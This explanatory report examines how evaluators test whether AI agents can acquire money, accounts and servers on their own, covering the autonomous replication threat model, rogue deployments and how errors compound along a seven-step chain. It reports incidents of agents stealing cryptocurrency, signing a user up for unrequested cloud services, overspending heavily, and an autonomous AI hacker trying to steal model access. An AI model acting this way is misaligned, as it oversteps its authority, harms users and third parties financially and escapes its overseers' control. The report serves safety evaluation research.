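# Separate subtasks and full chains in testing whether AI agents can acquire resources

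## What resource-acquisition tests measure

Researchers use resource-acquisition tests to find out whether an AI system can get money, online accounts or computing power that nobody gave it. Most of these tests cover a single step, such as opening a Bitcoin wallet, signing up for an email address or renting a server. A few cover the whole sequence. A system may complete every step when a researcher sets each one up separately, yet fail to obtain and pay for a server when it starts with nothing. Single-step tests are much easier to run, so they supply most of the evidence, and it matters how well their results predict performance on the full sequence.

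### Agents that could pay their own way

The tests evaluate agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them act, for example by running commands or using websites. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, call that software a harness; other researchers call it scaffolding. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe the usual loop. The software sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of available actions. The model writes out some reasoning and picks an action. The software carries it out, adds the result to the text the model sees, and prompts the model for the next action. A test score therefore applies to a particular pairing of model and software. Kinniment and colleagues stress that someone else could build a more capable agent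 from the same model, with better scaffolding or further training.

An AI agent normally depends on a sponsor, who supplies its logins, computing power and means of payment and can end its work by revoking them (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Sovereign Agent*). An agent that could earn money and buy its own computing power would no longer depend on a sponsor in this way. Kinniment and colleagues, writing for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worry mainly about what happens once a system can support and copy itself. An evaluator then has to consider what the system might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which makes it very hard to estimate the most harm it could do.

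Governments address this concern as "loss of control". The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI lists it as one of four systemic risks to be assessed, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes autonomously earning or seizing money and computing resources among the relevant abilities. The evidence is limited. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and gave autonomous replication their weakest grade, "speculative", because the two studies they had on it reported conflicting results.

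More recent models look more worrying. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with its evaluators. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. Starting a rogue deployment is related to acquiring resources but is not the same, because an agent inside a company might use machines it can already reach and never need to earn money for new ones.

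### Which parts of ARA are resource acquisition

METR's name for the larger ability is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. By the definition of Kinniment and colleagues, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

1. earn an income, either legally (as a freelancer, say) or through cybercrime;
2. turn that income, or anything else of value it holds, into extra computing power;
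3. copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its scaffolding to other machines, get them running there, and make itself more capable;
4. recognise when a strategy has failed and adopt another.

Resource acquisition covers the first two steps. Installing copies uses the resources gained in those steps. An agent may need to change strategy at any point, so changing strategy is not a separate step, and a test of one self-contained step gives the agent little occasion to do it. The definition excludes stealing the weights from the developer because METR's researchers wanted a threshold that would still be informative if the weights had already leaked.

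### Seven links

A simple chain from nothing to a self-funded server has seven links. Each of them needs something that an earlier one produced.

| Link | What the agent does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Account | Opens an email or service account | An address that receives confirmation messages, and a login |
| 2. Money | Earns money or persuades someone to send it | A payer who is ready to pay |
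| 3. Wallet | Sets up a wallet | Funds, and the keys for spending them |
| 4. Identity | Passes any identity check | An account with permission to buy |
| 5. Server | Rents a server with a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models | The address and login of a working machine |
| 6. Model | Installs a model and starts it | A running program that can do paid work |
| 7. Bill | Keeps paying for the server | More running time, in which to earn again |

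The order is partly a convention. An agent could set up its wallet before it looks for work, and a hosting company might check identity at sign-up or never. The dependencies are less flexible, since payment requires keys and a server requires payment. The sixth link goes slightly beyond resource acquisition into the third part of ARA, because an empty server earns nothing. Any useful model is enough for this link, so the agent does not have to copy itself.

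In a full chain, the agent carries ordinary items from one step to the next, such as a password, a key file or a network address. It has to save each one and find it again, perhaps hours later, and it can fail at this even when it completed the step itself correctly. One of METR's 2023 agents created a Bitcoin wallet and then got stuck trying to access the wallet's credentials.

Links 3 and 4 differ in whether an agent needs a legal identity. An agent can hold a cryptocurrency wallet without one, because whoever has the keys controls the money, but banks check who their customers are. Qu and colleagues expect agents to avoid these checks by buying from services that accept cryptocurrency, and they list some that already sell model access or cloud computing this way. If they are right, the identity check is a link that an agent can sometimes skip, and a test that requires it is harder than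 acquiring resources in the real world.

The seventh link is unlike the others in being a condition that the agent has to keep meeting. Qu and colleagues write it as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue that the agent can expect over some period, such as a week, and the costs on the right are for running the model, for outside tools, for servers and storage, for transaction fees, and for failures and repeated attempts. The last term ties the end of the chain to everything before it. An agent that gets through by trying each step many times has to pay for all the tries, so unreliability early on raises the income it needs later. The inequality also concerns averages, while bills fall due on particular dates. An agent that breaks even over a month can still lose its server in a bad week if it has no reserve. And the hosting company can always close the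 server, whatever the wallet holds.

### Three ways of testing the chain

A subtask is one step of the work that evaluators test on its own. In METR's 2023 suite, for example, each task had instructions for the agent, instructions for a human who prepared the environment, instructions for an overseer who might have to simulate part of the world, and criteria for calling the result complete, partial or failed. In one task, the agent had to install GPT-J, an open language model, on a cloud server. A human had already given it an Amazon Web Services account and taken care of the payment, so the agent attempted the sixth of the seven links and the practical part of the fifth.

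Subtasks are practical to repeat. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) generally ran each task ten times per model. Subtask results show which skills an agent has and which it lacks. They don't show whether the agent would have reached a given step in a full chain, or left things in a state that the next step could use.

A milestone is a marked point of progress within a chain. To test one in the middle, evaluators build a prepared state, which is a starting point that looks as if the agent had already passed the earlier milestones. For example, the agent might start on a machine with an email login in a file, a funded wallet and a verified account at a hosting company, and have to get a server running. Unlike a standalone subtask, which can end with a wallet that no later task uses, a milestone test starts and finishes at points in one particular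 chain, so results for neighbouring stretches fit together.

Milestone runs take more work because evaluators must build a believable state for every starting point and repair it when a website changes. They show how often the agent gets from one point to the next and where in the chain it fails most often. But a prepared state cannot easily reproduce the problems an agent might have left behind if it had done the earlier work itself, such as half-finished registrations, a key saved under a misleading name, or money wasted on the wrong server.

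An end-to-end run is one attempt at the whole chain from the starting point, without help. It is the only one of the three that tests every handover and makes the agent deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. It is also slow, expensive and hazardous, mostly because it involves contact with the real world.

Testing a full chain can lose real money and involve customers who have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the last link takes at least one billing period to observe. METR's overseers reviewed actions that would affect the outside world before they were carried out, and in rare cases blocked an action and simulated its result. In a task that involved stealing a student's login with a deceptive email, they redirected the agent's messages to themselves and played the student, who had consented to the test. One attempt at that task took more than a hundred actions. A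 person has to be available throughout, and a chain that includes finding work and waiting for payment would take far longer.

Real websites change, show puzzles meant to block automated visitors, and close accounts that look suspicious, so the same run may go differently a week later. Identity checks are especially awkward because an agent has no legal identity and would have to use a human's documents or false ones. A responsible laboratory can hardly let it try false documents on a real bank. If the agent succeeds completely, a funded model is left running on the open internet, and the evaluators must be certain they can stop it.

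These difficulties explain why evaluators split the chain, and why many supposedly full runs contain simulated parts. Uuk and colleagues suggest that highly realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may even be impossible under responsible research practice. They add that this would limit the evidence without indicating that the abilities are absent. Few full-chain attempts have been made, so a shortage of successes does not show that agents are unable to complete the chain.

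Kinniment and colleagues also split the chain into subtasks because their agents often failed to create accounts with web services. If every task had begun with a sign-up page, nearly every result would have been a failure for that reason, and all the scores might have jumped together once a model learned to register. An all-or-nothing test can stay at zero for years and then rise with very little warning. The researchers supplied credentials for most tasks so they could see how the agents did at other steps.

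### What a success rate means

An agent may act differently each time it attempts the same task, so its probability of success is the share of attempts that would succeed if evaluators repeated the identical test a very large number of times. Evaluators can estimate that share from a few runs, while a single run shows only whether the agent succeeded that time.

The variation persists even when evaluators fix the settings. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, and the share solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst run. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero did not eliminate the variation. Runs diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. On the office-software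 tasks of *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Scores varied most on complex tasks that spanned several applications, and the seven-link chain is also a task of this kind.

Some tasks give much steadier results. In one test from the *cua-speedrun* (2026) benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It earned full credit on all five attempts for 42 tasks and on none for six. Its overall rate of full success was about 87%, but it was close to certain to succeed on most tasks and close to certain to fail on a few. An average over subtasks can hide this difference. If a chain requires one of the tasks the agent almost always fails, the chain will fail nearly every time, even if the average is high.

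Good estimates also need many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared coding agents on a task that runs safely inside a sealed container, and calculated that telling them apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent. That many runs seems impractical for a chain that involves weeks of waiting and real customers.

### When the links predict the chain

Subtask scores have risen substantially. RepliBench, AISI's set of tests for the skills AI models need to replicate themselves, includes passing financial firms' customer identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. Yet AISI judged models at that time unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions, and warned that the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions.

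Results on separate subtasks can overestimate or underestimate an agent's ability to complete the full chain. They can overestimate it because a full run requires success at every step, the agent has to work with the results of its own earlier mistakes, and the real steps are harder than the simplified ones. They can underestimate it because an agent outside the laboratory may notice a failure and try again, or find a route that avoids the step it cannot manage, and a developer may get more out of the same model with better scaffolding. The two errors have different consequences for anyone using the tests to decide on safeguards. Overrating an agent leads to precautions that are not yet needed, while underrating one can mean that the first successful full run happens outside a test.

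## How the chain is divided and what the division leaves out

METR's 2023 study clearly shows the choices evaluators make when they divide the chain, and later tests repeat most of them. Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks related to ARA. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. One was to count the dogs in a picture, and another was to increase the amount of text that LLaMA, an open language model, could take in at once.

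The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones. None completed the GPT-J installation, the phishing task aimed at the student's login, or the Bitcoin wallet task, although one agent did create a wallet.

It is unclear how much of this failure was due to GPT-4 and how much to the software around it. In the LessWrong discussion of *ARC Evals new report* (ARC Evals was METR's earlier name), a reader said they had achieved one of the goals in about 20 minutes with a publicly available agent they had never used before. The reader thought that a moderately technical person could piece together a solution to nearly all the tasks. The researchers replied that their example agents had not managed to count the dogs, but that they had never claimed GPT-4 was unable to do it. A person who pieces together a solution does some of the planning, so the reader's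 claim about nearly all the tasks is partly about people working with agents.

### Making a task stand alone

A task can stand alone only if the evaluators provide whatever the earlier steps would have produced. METR supplied credentials for most of its tasks, which can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an agent gets through sign-up once in twenty attempts, and evaluators want to know whether it can install a model on a rented server. If every run starts at the sign-up page, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of ten runs will reach the installation. The evaluators would need about 200 runs to see ten installation attempts, but only ten runs if they supplied an account.

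Supplying accounts in a test also resembles how people now use agents. According to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026), consumer agents are getting access to inboxes, browsers and payment accounts. If such an agent began to gather resources for itself, it would already have several of the seven links, whereas an agent running from leaked weights, with no user behind it, would have to build them all. So whether a supplied account makes a test too easy depends on which situation the evaluators are worried about.

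Testers can supply an agent with accounts more easily than with other people to interact with. METR's overseers played the student themselves, while OpenAI uses a second model in a test called MakeMePay. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* describes the test (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests). One model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays a target who has just received $100 and is supposed to use it rationally. The model behind deep research, OpenAI's web research agent, obtained a payment in 36% of conversations.

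It's hard to tell whether this figure overstates or understates how well an agent would do outside the simulation. The simulated target has money and always answers, while most strangers would ignore the message. But an agent on the open internet could write to thousands of strangers and would need only a few of them to pay.

Tests of paid work also simulate the customer. SWE-Lancer, another OpenAI test, uses real freelance software jobs and assigns each one the fee the original freelancer received. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports that the model "earned" $41,625 on coding jobs and $144,500 on jobs that involved choosing the best of several proposals, out of a possible $500,800. Nobody paid the model; the test counts a fee as earned when the code passes tests written by professional engineers, or when the model picks the correct proposal. The result is decent evidence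 that GPT-4.5 could do some work that people pay for, but not that it could find a client, persuade them to hire it, or receive the payment.

METR also overrode refusals, so a model that declined to continue did not automatically fail the task. This makes sense in a test of ability, because a model that refuses might do the task once somebody had trained the refusals out of it. AISI notes that basic techniques do this cheaply when a model's weights are openly available. In a full chain, however, a refusal stops the agent just as a technical mistake does, and a model may refuse at many points in a chain that includes asking strangers for money and presenting identity documents. Subtask scores with refusals overridden are therefore best suited to estimating what a model could do without working safety training.

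### What the agent no longer has to do

A subtask's instructions usually state which step the agent should take. One of OpenAI's tasks is to run the open model Mistral 7B in a Docker container, a package for running software. The instructions give the network address at which the model must respond, the format of the requests, and a way to reach a machine with a GPU. In a full chain, the agent might have only a broad aim, such as staying in operation. It would have to work out for itself that it needs a wallet before it can pay a hosting company that takes cryptocurrency.

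Recent agents do seem to take some steps of this kind unasked. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never Asked For*, reports that Christian Posta, an executive at Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it and also signed him up for Amazon cloud services he had not requested. This is a single anecdote, and it is as much an example of misjudging which steps are needed as of recognising a needed step.

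The order of steps matters because some steps incur ongoing costs. A hosting company that bills by the hour charges for a GPU even when it is idle, so an agent that rents one before looking for work pays for it during the search. At $2 an hour, a three-day search would cost $144. Separate tests of renting and earning could give this agent full marks for both, because neither test would include the idle days.

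When subtasks are tested separately, the evaluators also supply information that the agent would have to keep track of itself in a full chain. For example, an agent might open an email account in the first step of the chain and two days later rent a server, whose login is sent to that address. To use the server, the agent needs the email address, the password and some record that it is expecting the message. A separate subtask would give the agent the server login in its instructions.

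If an employee opens a cloud account for the test, the employee proves their identity and provides a means of payment, so the agent doesn't have to pass the identity check. This may also make later steps easier, because a hosting company probably has less reason to suspend an account with a real person and a valid card behind it than one that an agent opened an hour ago with a new email address.

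Websites' checks are changing, so it is hard to say how much this omission matters. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes a check that AI agents are meant to pass. The visitor must read a report of about 600 to 1,100 words and answer a question about it. The researchers tested the design on eight language models and on two simple scripts that match text without understanding it. A site with such a check would admit agents, whereas a CAPTCHA, the puzzle for telling people from programs, is meant to keep them out. An agent would still face a bank's identity checks, which this design would not help it pass.

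Separate tests also let the agent start each step with a new budget, whereas all the steps in a full chain share one. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes a case that shows how much this can matter. In May 2026, an agent assigned to scan a hobbyists' computer network rented five large Amazon servers, each with 48 processors, when a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The bill came to $6,531.30 in 24 hours. The agent's operator asked the community for donations to cover it, though Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

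This was a success as a test of renting servers, but it would probably have ended a chain in which the agent had to cover its own costs. The original bill would have paid for the small server for more than fifty years. The operator had set no spending limit, so the software around the model was partly at fault.

*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) measures the same weakness. The researchers gave language-model agents planning requests with a shared spending limit. The agents released plans that exceeded the limit in 15–30% of cases, and in another 8–13% they broke an itinerary rule they had been shown. Giving the agents a test to apply before releasing a plan stopped the overspending but not the other failures. This suggests that a builder could fix much of the budgeting problem with ordinary software. A full-chain estimate should therefore say whether the agent has such a spending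 check, since the same model could go bankrupt without one.

### When the test is harder than the real step

Dividing the chain can also make a step harder than it would be in practice. To grade a step, evaluators have to decide what counts as success, which often means prescribing one route. METR asked for a Bitcoin wallet, but an agent that needed to pay for a server might use another currency or a payment account its user already has. METR also asked for GPT-J, but an agent trying to earn money could install whichever useful model was easiest to set up. OpenAI's instructions are even narrower. An agent that otherwise followed them but put Mistral 7B at the wrong address would miss the stated requirement, even though its server might be able to do paid work.

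Renting a server can be much simpler than opening an account with a large cloud company. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, describe a system of servers that share media files and pay for themselves in Bitcoin. Each server has its own wallet, and every twelve hours its program determines whether to renew the lease, rent another server, or send its remaining money to a healthier server before its own lease expires. These decisions are scripted and don't require a language model.

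The researchers ran the program against replicas of the Bitcoin payment network and of SporeStack, a marketplace for rented servers. Starting with €10,000, the system grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running over 510 days. If the real marketplace behaves like the replica, an agent could rent and renew servers by installing a fairly simple program, without having to sign up with a big provider. Two of the seven links would then need very little from the model. The result is limited because sharing files doesn't require a GPU, and machines that can run a large model cost much more. The researchers also supplied the starting money and simulated the income, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent could earn money.

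Agents may also find routes that the evaluators did not intend. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that, in one test, an agent lacked the cryptocurrency for a transaction fee and took some from an account it did not own. An evaluator who had assumed that it must earn the fee or stop would have underestimated the agent, and scores based on prescribed milestones can underestimate agents for the same reason.

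Theft isn't always the easier route. *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Sizov, 2026; Ukrainian for "The biggest obstacle to AI's development is paying for computing") describes an attack on the AI company Perplexity. An autonomous AI hacker tried for two weeks to steal access to Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, so that it could use advanced models at Perplexity's expense, but it failed.

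### Separate steps at the end of 2026

Agents are much better at the separate steps than they were in 2023, but the public evidence is better for some steps, such as installing a model, than for others. In its 2024 tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI gave the model access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and asked it to load an open language model there. Some versions of the tasks offered hints or covered only one part of the work. GPT-4o scored 0% on the autonomous replication tasks. By February 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 40% on OpenAI's resource-acquisition tasks, and deep research scored about 78%. Refusals probably don't explain GPT-4.5's lower score, because the version without safety measures scored only 25%.

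OpenAI described these tasks as "necessary substeps" that a highly autonomous model should manage before it reaches a dangerous level of ability. A high score is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show how much more a model would need to reach that level. The scores are also averages over a changing collection of tasks that includes simplified pieces of the main ones, so an average could rise while a model still failed some of the main tasks completely. The models worked in a command-line environment, with a GPU supplied when needed, and OpenAI had removed one browser task before it tested deep research. Opening accounts and passing identity checks mostly happen on websites, so these scores are weak evidence about the early part of the chain.

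Cloud sign-up seems to be getting easier for a reason that has little to do with smarter models. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can now open a full Amazon Web Services account from start to finish. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside services, and so avoids the web forms that defeated METR's agents. A connection like this could raise the success of many agents at once, and the companies that run it could also restrict it. Ganglani describes the feature and its security risks but gives no success rate to compare with earlier tests. Opening an account for a legitimate user also doesn't show that an agent could open one with no person or company behind it.

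Tests of payments have become more realistic. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) ran 12 configurations of models and settings on 80 payment tasks each, 960 runs in total. The agents made real transfers on a public network in USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar. Simulated sellers with different prices and deliveries shared one receiving wallet, so the evaluators could use real money without involving outside merchants.

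Each task came with a budget, and the agent had to choose a seller, decide what to check before paying, and submit an expense report. In 26 of the tasks, the main difficulty was an adversarial transaction. Automatic checks graded the agent's answer, transactions and report. This design restores some of what earlier subtasks removed, especially the need to track spending across purchases, but the client still provides the money.

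The published results for identity checks are older. In AISI's RepliBench results from the third quarter of 2025, the leading models did best on simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and struggled more with copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. Newer models have probably improved on the simplified identity checks, but those checks don't test how an agent would fare with a real bank, which can ask for more documents or freeze the account later.

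METR has also come to rely on more than task scores. In its November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated the ability to acquire and keep resources independently of humans as part of one of its two main threat models. It also considered the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's statements about the model's training and expected abilities. This evidence can help evaluators notice weaknesses that a pass or fail grade would hide, such as an agent that succeeds by luck, but it also makes them dependent on what the developer tells them.

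Getting money may now be the hardest part of the chain. Sizov wrote in December 2026 that the need to find and pay for computing power could be what is holding back the spread of rogue agents. Tests of separate subtasks offer little evidence of this, because they tend to supply the money or the machine, or to credit the agent with fees that no client has paid.

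## How errors compound along the chain

An evaluator who has a success rate for each of the seven links will naturally want to multiply them to estimate the full chain. This works, but only with the right rates. For the chain to succeed, the agent has to open the account, then find a payer having opened the account, then set up a wallet having done both, and so on. So

P(full chain) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(7 | 1, …, 6)

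Here P(1) is the chance of completing link 1, and the vertical bar means "given". For example, P(3 | 1, 2) is the share of runs that complete the third link, out of those that completed the first two. This product rule is exact even if the links depend on each other or differ in difficulty.

If an agent completes each of the seven links in 90% of the runs that reach it, it completes the whole chain in 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 900 get past the first link and 810 past the second, and in 478 the agent is still paying for a server at the end. If the rate for each link is 97%, the agent completes the chain in 81% of runs.

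The number of links, seven, depends partly on how one divides the chain. Each link consists of many smaller actions, and if a link takes ten of them, a 90% success rate per link is equivalent to about 99% per action. An agent that gets one action in a hundred wrong, and never corrects its errors, has roughly an even chance of completing all seventy actions.

For a given average success rate, a chain is most likely to succeed when all its links have equal rates. Suppose six links succeed 99% of the time and the identity check succeeds 10% of the time. The average is just over 86%, but the chain succeeds only 9% of the time, whereas seven links at that average rate would give 36%. Raising the average subtask score to the seventh power therefore tends to overestimate how often an agent with one weak link completes the chain.

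### Why the ability can seem to appear suddenly

The success rate on the full chain rises slowly at first and then quickly as the success rates on the subtasks improve. The table assumes that all seven subtasks have the same success rate.

| Success at each link | Success on the full chain | Chance that ten full runs include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 70% | 8% | 58% |
| 80% | 21% | 90% |
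| 90% | 48% | over 99% |
| 97% | 81% | over 99% |

Suppose three generations of a model have success rates of 50%, 70% and 90% on each link. In ten full runs of each model, an evaluator would probably see no successes from the first, one or none from the second, and about five from the third. The third model would seem to have acquired a new ability, although every link had improved by the same twenty points each time. That jump matters to anyone worried about agents finishing the chain, but the subtask scores would show no similar jump.

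The last few points of reliability matter even more in long chains. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s, if each step succeeds with probability p:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing a chain of between six and seven steps. At 99% the chain can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 690. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a subtask benchmark, yet it makes the feasible chain ten times longer. Each doubling of the feasible length also takes a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last. An even chance of success requires 50% accuracy for one step, 71% for two, 84% for four, 92% for eight and 96% for sixteen.

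The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an intuition, then show that real models don't follow it. For an agent that can retry a sign-up form, the formula's largest omission is error correction.

### What separate tests leave out

In the product rule, every success rate after the first is conditional on the agent having completed the earlier links. Separate tests instead measure the success rate from a starting point that the evaluators set up, and this rate can be higher or lower than the conditional one.

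An agent can complete a full chain more often than the product of its subtask success rates predicts when the subtasks share a cause of failure. Suppose an agent starts each run by working out its setting, such as which tools it has and whether its files will still be there tomorrow. In 90% of runs it understands the setting and completes every subtask it tries, and in the other 10% it misunderstands and completes none. Testing each subtask separately would give a success rate of 90%, and multiplying the rates for a chain of seven subtasks would give 48%. The true rate for the chain is 90%, because an agent that has passed the first subtask must have understood the setting and will pass the rest.

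In a milder version, the agent has a 99% chance of completing each link in half of its runs and an 81% chance in the other half. The average for each link is still 90%, but the chain succeeds 58% of the time.

There is good evidence that agents' failures cluster in roughly this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its average success rate is 50%. Treating attempts as independent would then imply a 25% chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed, but the actual chance would be about 42%.

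This evidence concerns repeated attempts at one task. Two different links, such as opening a wallet and installing a model, presumably have less in common, so the benefit to the chain should be smaller. A shared cause also helps only if it varies between runs, because a link that always fails stops every chain that needs it.

Poor handovers, by contrast, make the chain succeed less often than the separately tested rates imply. Suppose an agent opens an account but enters an email address it can't read. The site accepts the form, so a test of the first link counts as a success. Four links later, the hosting company sends the server's login to that address and the agent can't continue. If this happens in one in five of the runs that pass the first link, and all the separately tested rates are 90%, the chain succeeds 38% of the time instead of 48%. If instead each of the six handovers spoils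 only 5% of otherwise successful runs, the chain succeeds 35% of the time.

Handover errors are also easy to misattribute. In the email example, the run fails at the fifth link, so someone counting failures by link would conclude that the agent is bad at renting servers, even though a separate test would show that it does this well.

For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents and classified the failures. In several of their examples, an agent continues with a false belief about an earlier step. In one, a command fails for lack of permission, but the agent doesn't notice and keeps issuing commands that depend on it. In another, a page loads slowly behind a pop-up and the agent starts acting on the wrong person's profile. The researchers also found that planning and memory failures made up a larger share of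 all failures as tasks got longer. Testing subtasks separately rarely reveals either kind of failure.

### Measured chains

Nobody seems to have measured both the separate and the conditional success rates for a resource-acquisition chain. A robotics study measured both for a much simpler chain, and its results show where multiplying the separate rates gives the wrong answer. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) built a control system at Apple for a humanoid robot. They tested six skills separately and then combined some of them into chains. The expected figures below are the products of the single-skill rates.

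| Chain | Expected, simulation | Measured, simulation | Expected, real robot | Measured, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door, walk to an object | 89% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Crouch under an obstacle, sit on a chair | 80% | 73% | 85% | 60% |
| Crouch, walk to an object, push a box | 87% | 64% | 81% | 50% |

The simulated results come from 500 runs per chain and the real ones from only ten, all in one room, so the simulated columns deserve more weight.

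When the researchers tested each skill separately in simulation, the robot in the first chain got through the door 91% of the time and reached the object 98% of the time. Within the chain, it got through the door 85% of the time and then reached the object in 83% of those cases. The measured rate for doing both was 71%, the product of those two rates.

Most of the shortfall comes from the second step. Changing only its rate, from 98% to 83%, would lower the product from 89% to 76%. The robot often came through the door turned so that it couldn't see the object, and in tests on the real robot it sometimes finished crouching with its head turned away from the box. It had completed the first step by any reasonable grading, but was badly placed for the second. The drop at the door can't be a handover error, because the door was the first step. It may reflect the different set of simulated rooms,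 or the planning model that the researchers added for the chains.

The chains succeeded less often than the product of the separate subtasks' success rates would predict, even though this planning model could retry a failed step. Hu and colleagues suggest adding basic behaviours, such as turning on the spot to search. A similar behaviour for an agent would be checking its inbox before leaving the sign-up page.

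SkillHorizon, a benchmark of office-style work, is closer to what a software agent does. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave each of five language models 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. The activities within a task depend on one another's outputs and share resources. They measured a task's size by the amount of text, in tokens, that passed between a reference program and its tools when the program completed it. Sizes ranged from about 64,000 tokens to a million.

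Averaged over the five models, the share of "local goals" that agents had met by the end fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks to 46.8% on the largest. A local goal is one piece of the business work, so this share measures partial progress. Goals that an agent never reached count as unmet, so the share is not the success rate on the steps an agent attempted. The success rate on whole tasks, averaged from the published results for the same models, fell from about 76% to 22%.

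Much of the fall in local goals seems to come from agents stopping early. Liu and colleagues examined the runs in which an agent submitted a final answer that failed. At the smallest size, 2.4% of these runs had met less than a quarter of the goals with more than half of the permitted tool calls left. At the largest size, the share was 54.0%. The product rule can treat stopping early as a failure at the next link, but testing that link separately would not reveal it, because an agent with only one thing to do has no reason to think it has done enough.

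The study also measured fairly directly how often handovers between stages failed. In the simulated social media campaigns, the next stage sometimes rejected results that agents submitted after running ready-made scripts successfully. The rejection rate rose from 3.4% in the smallest tasks to 16.5% in the largest. The rejected values usually matched the script's output, but they came from the wrong historical source or did not account for how busy an audience currently was.

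Models also did worse when an activity needed an earlier output that was no longer in the text they could see. Their first submission passed 84.5% of the time when the output was still visible, and 77.2% of the time when the software had removed it to save space. In a chain that spans several days, an agent would often need something that had been removed, such as the password it chose on the first day.

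An agent can meet most of a task's goals and still fail the task. In the finance setting, GPT-5.6 Sol met 93.7% of local goals in the smallest tasks and 85.8% in the largest, but it completed 66.7% of the smallest tasks and none of the largest. A similar agent in a resource-acquisition chain might have a wallet, an account and a running server, and still be unable to pay the next bill.

Both studies found that work which looked complete on its own caused problems in later steps, and shared causes were not strong enough to hide this. These results make it hard to treat independence between steps as the safe default, but they come from other kinds of task. A robot's heading has no exact counterpart in a sign-up form, and the simulated businesses never refuse an agent an account.

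Researchers sometimes describe all such shortfalls as a "compositionality gap", the difference between success on subtasks and success on the task composed from them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and concluded that competence at separate skills does not reliably produce end-to-end success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each of seven links and 48% of the time on the whole chain has a large gap, but multiplying the success rates of the links explains all of it. Only a chain rate below 48% would need a further explanation, such as bad handovers between links.

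### A constant risk of failure

When nobody has measured the links, one can try to predict success from the length of the work. The simplest way to do this is to assume that every stretch of work carries the same risk of failure. Statisticians call the risk of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, the hazard. If the hazard is constant, success declines like a radioactive isotope:

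S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h is the half-life, the length at which the chance is 50%. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

Ord (2025) proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* to explain METR's data on software tasks. It follows from the product rule if a task consists of many equally long pieces that must all succeed, each with the same independent risk of failure. Lengths are in human working time, so a "one-hour task" takes a skilled person an hour, however long the agent spends on it.

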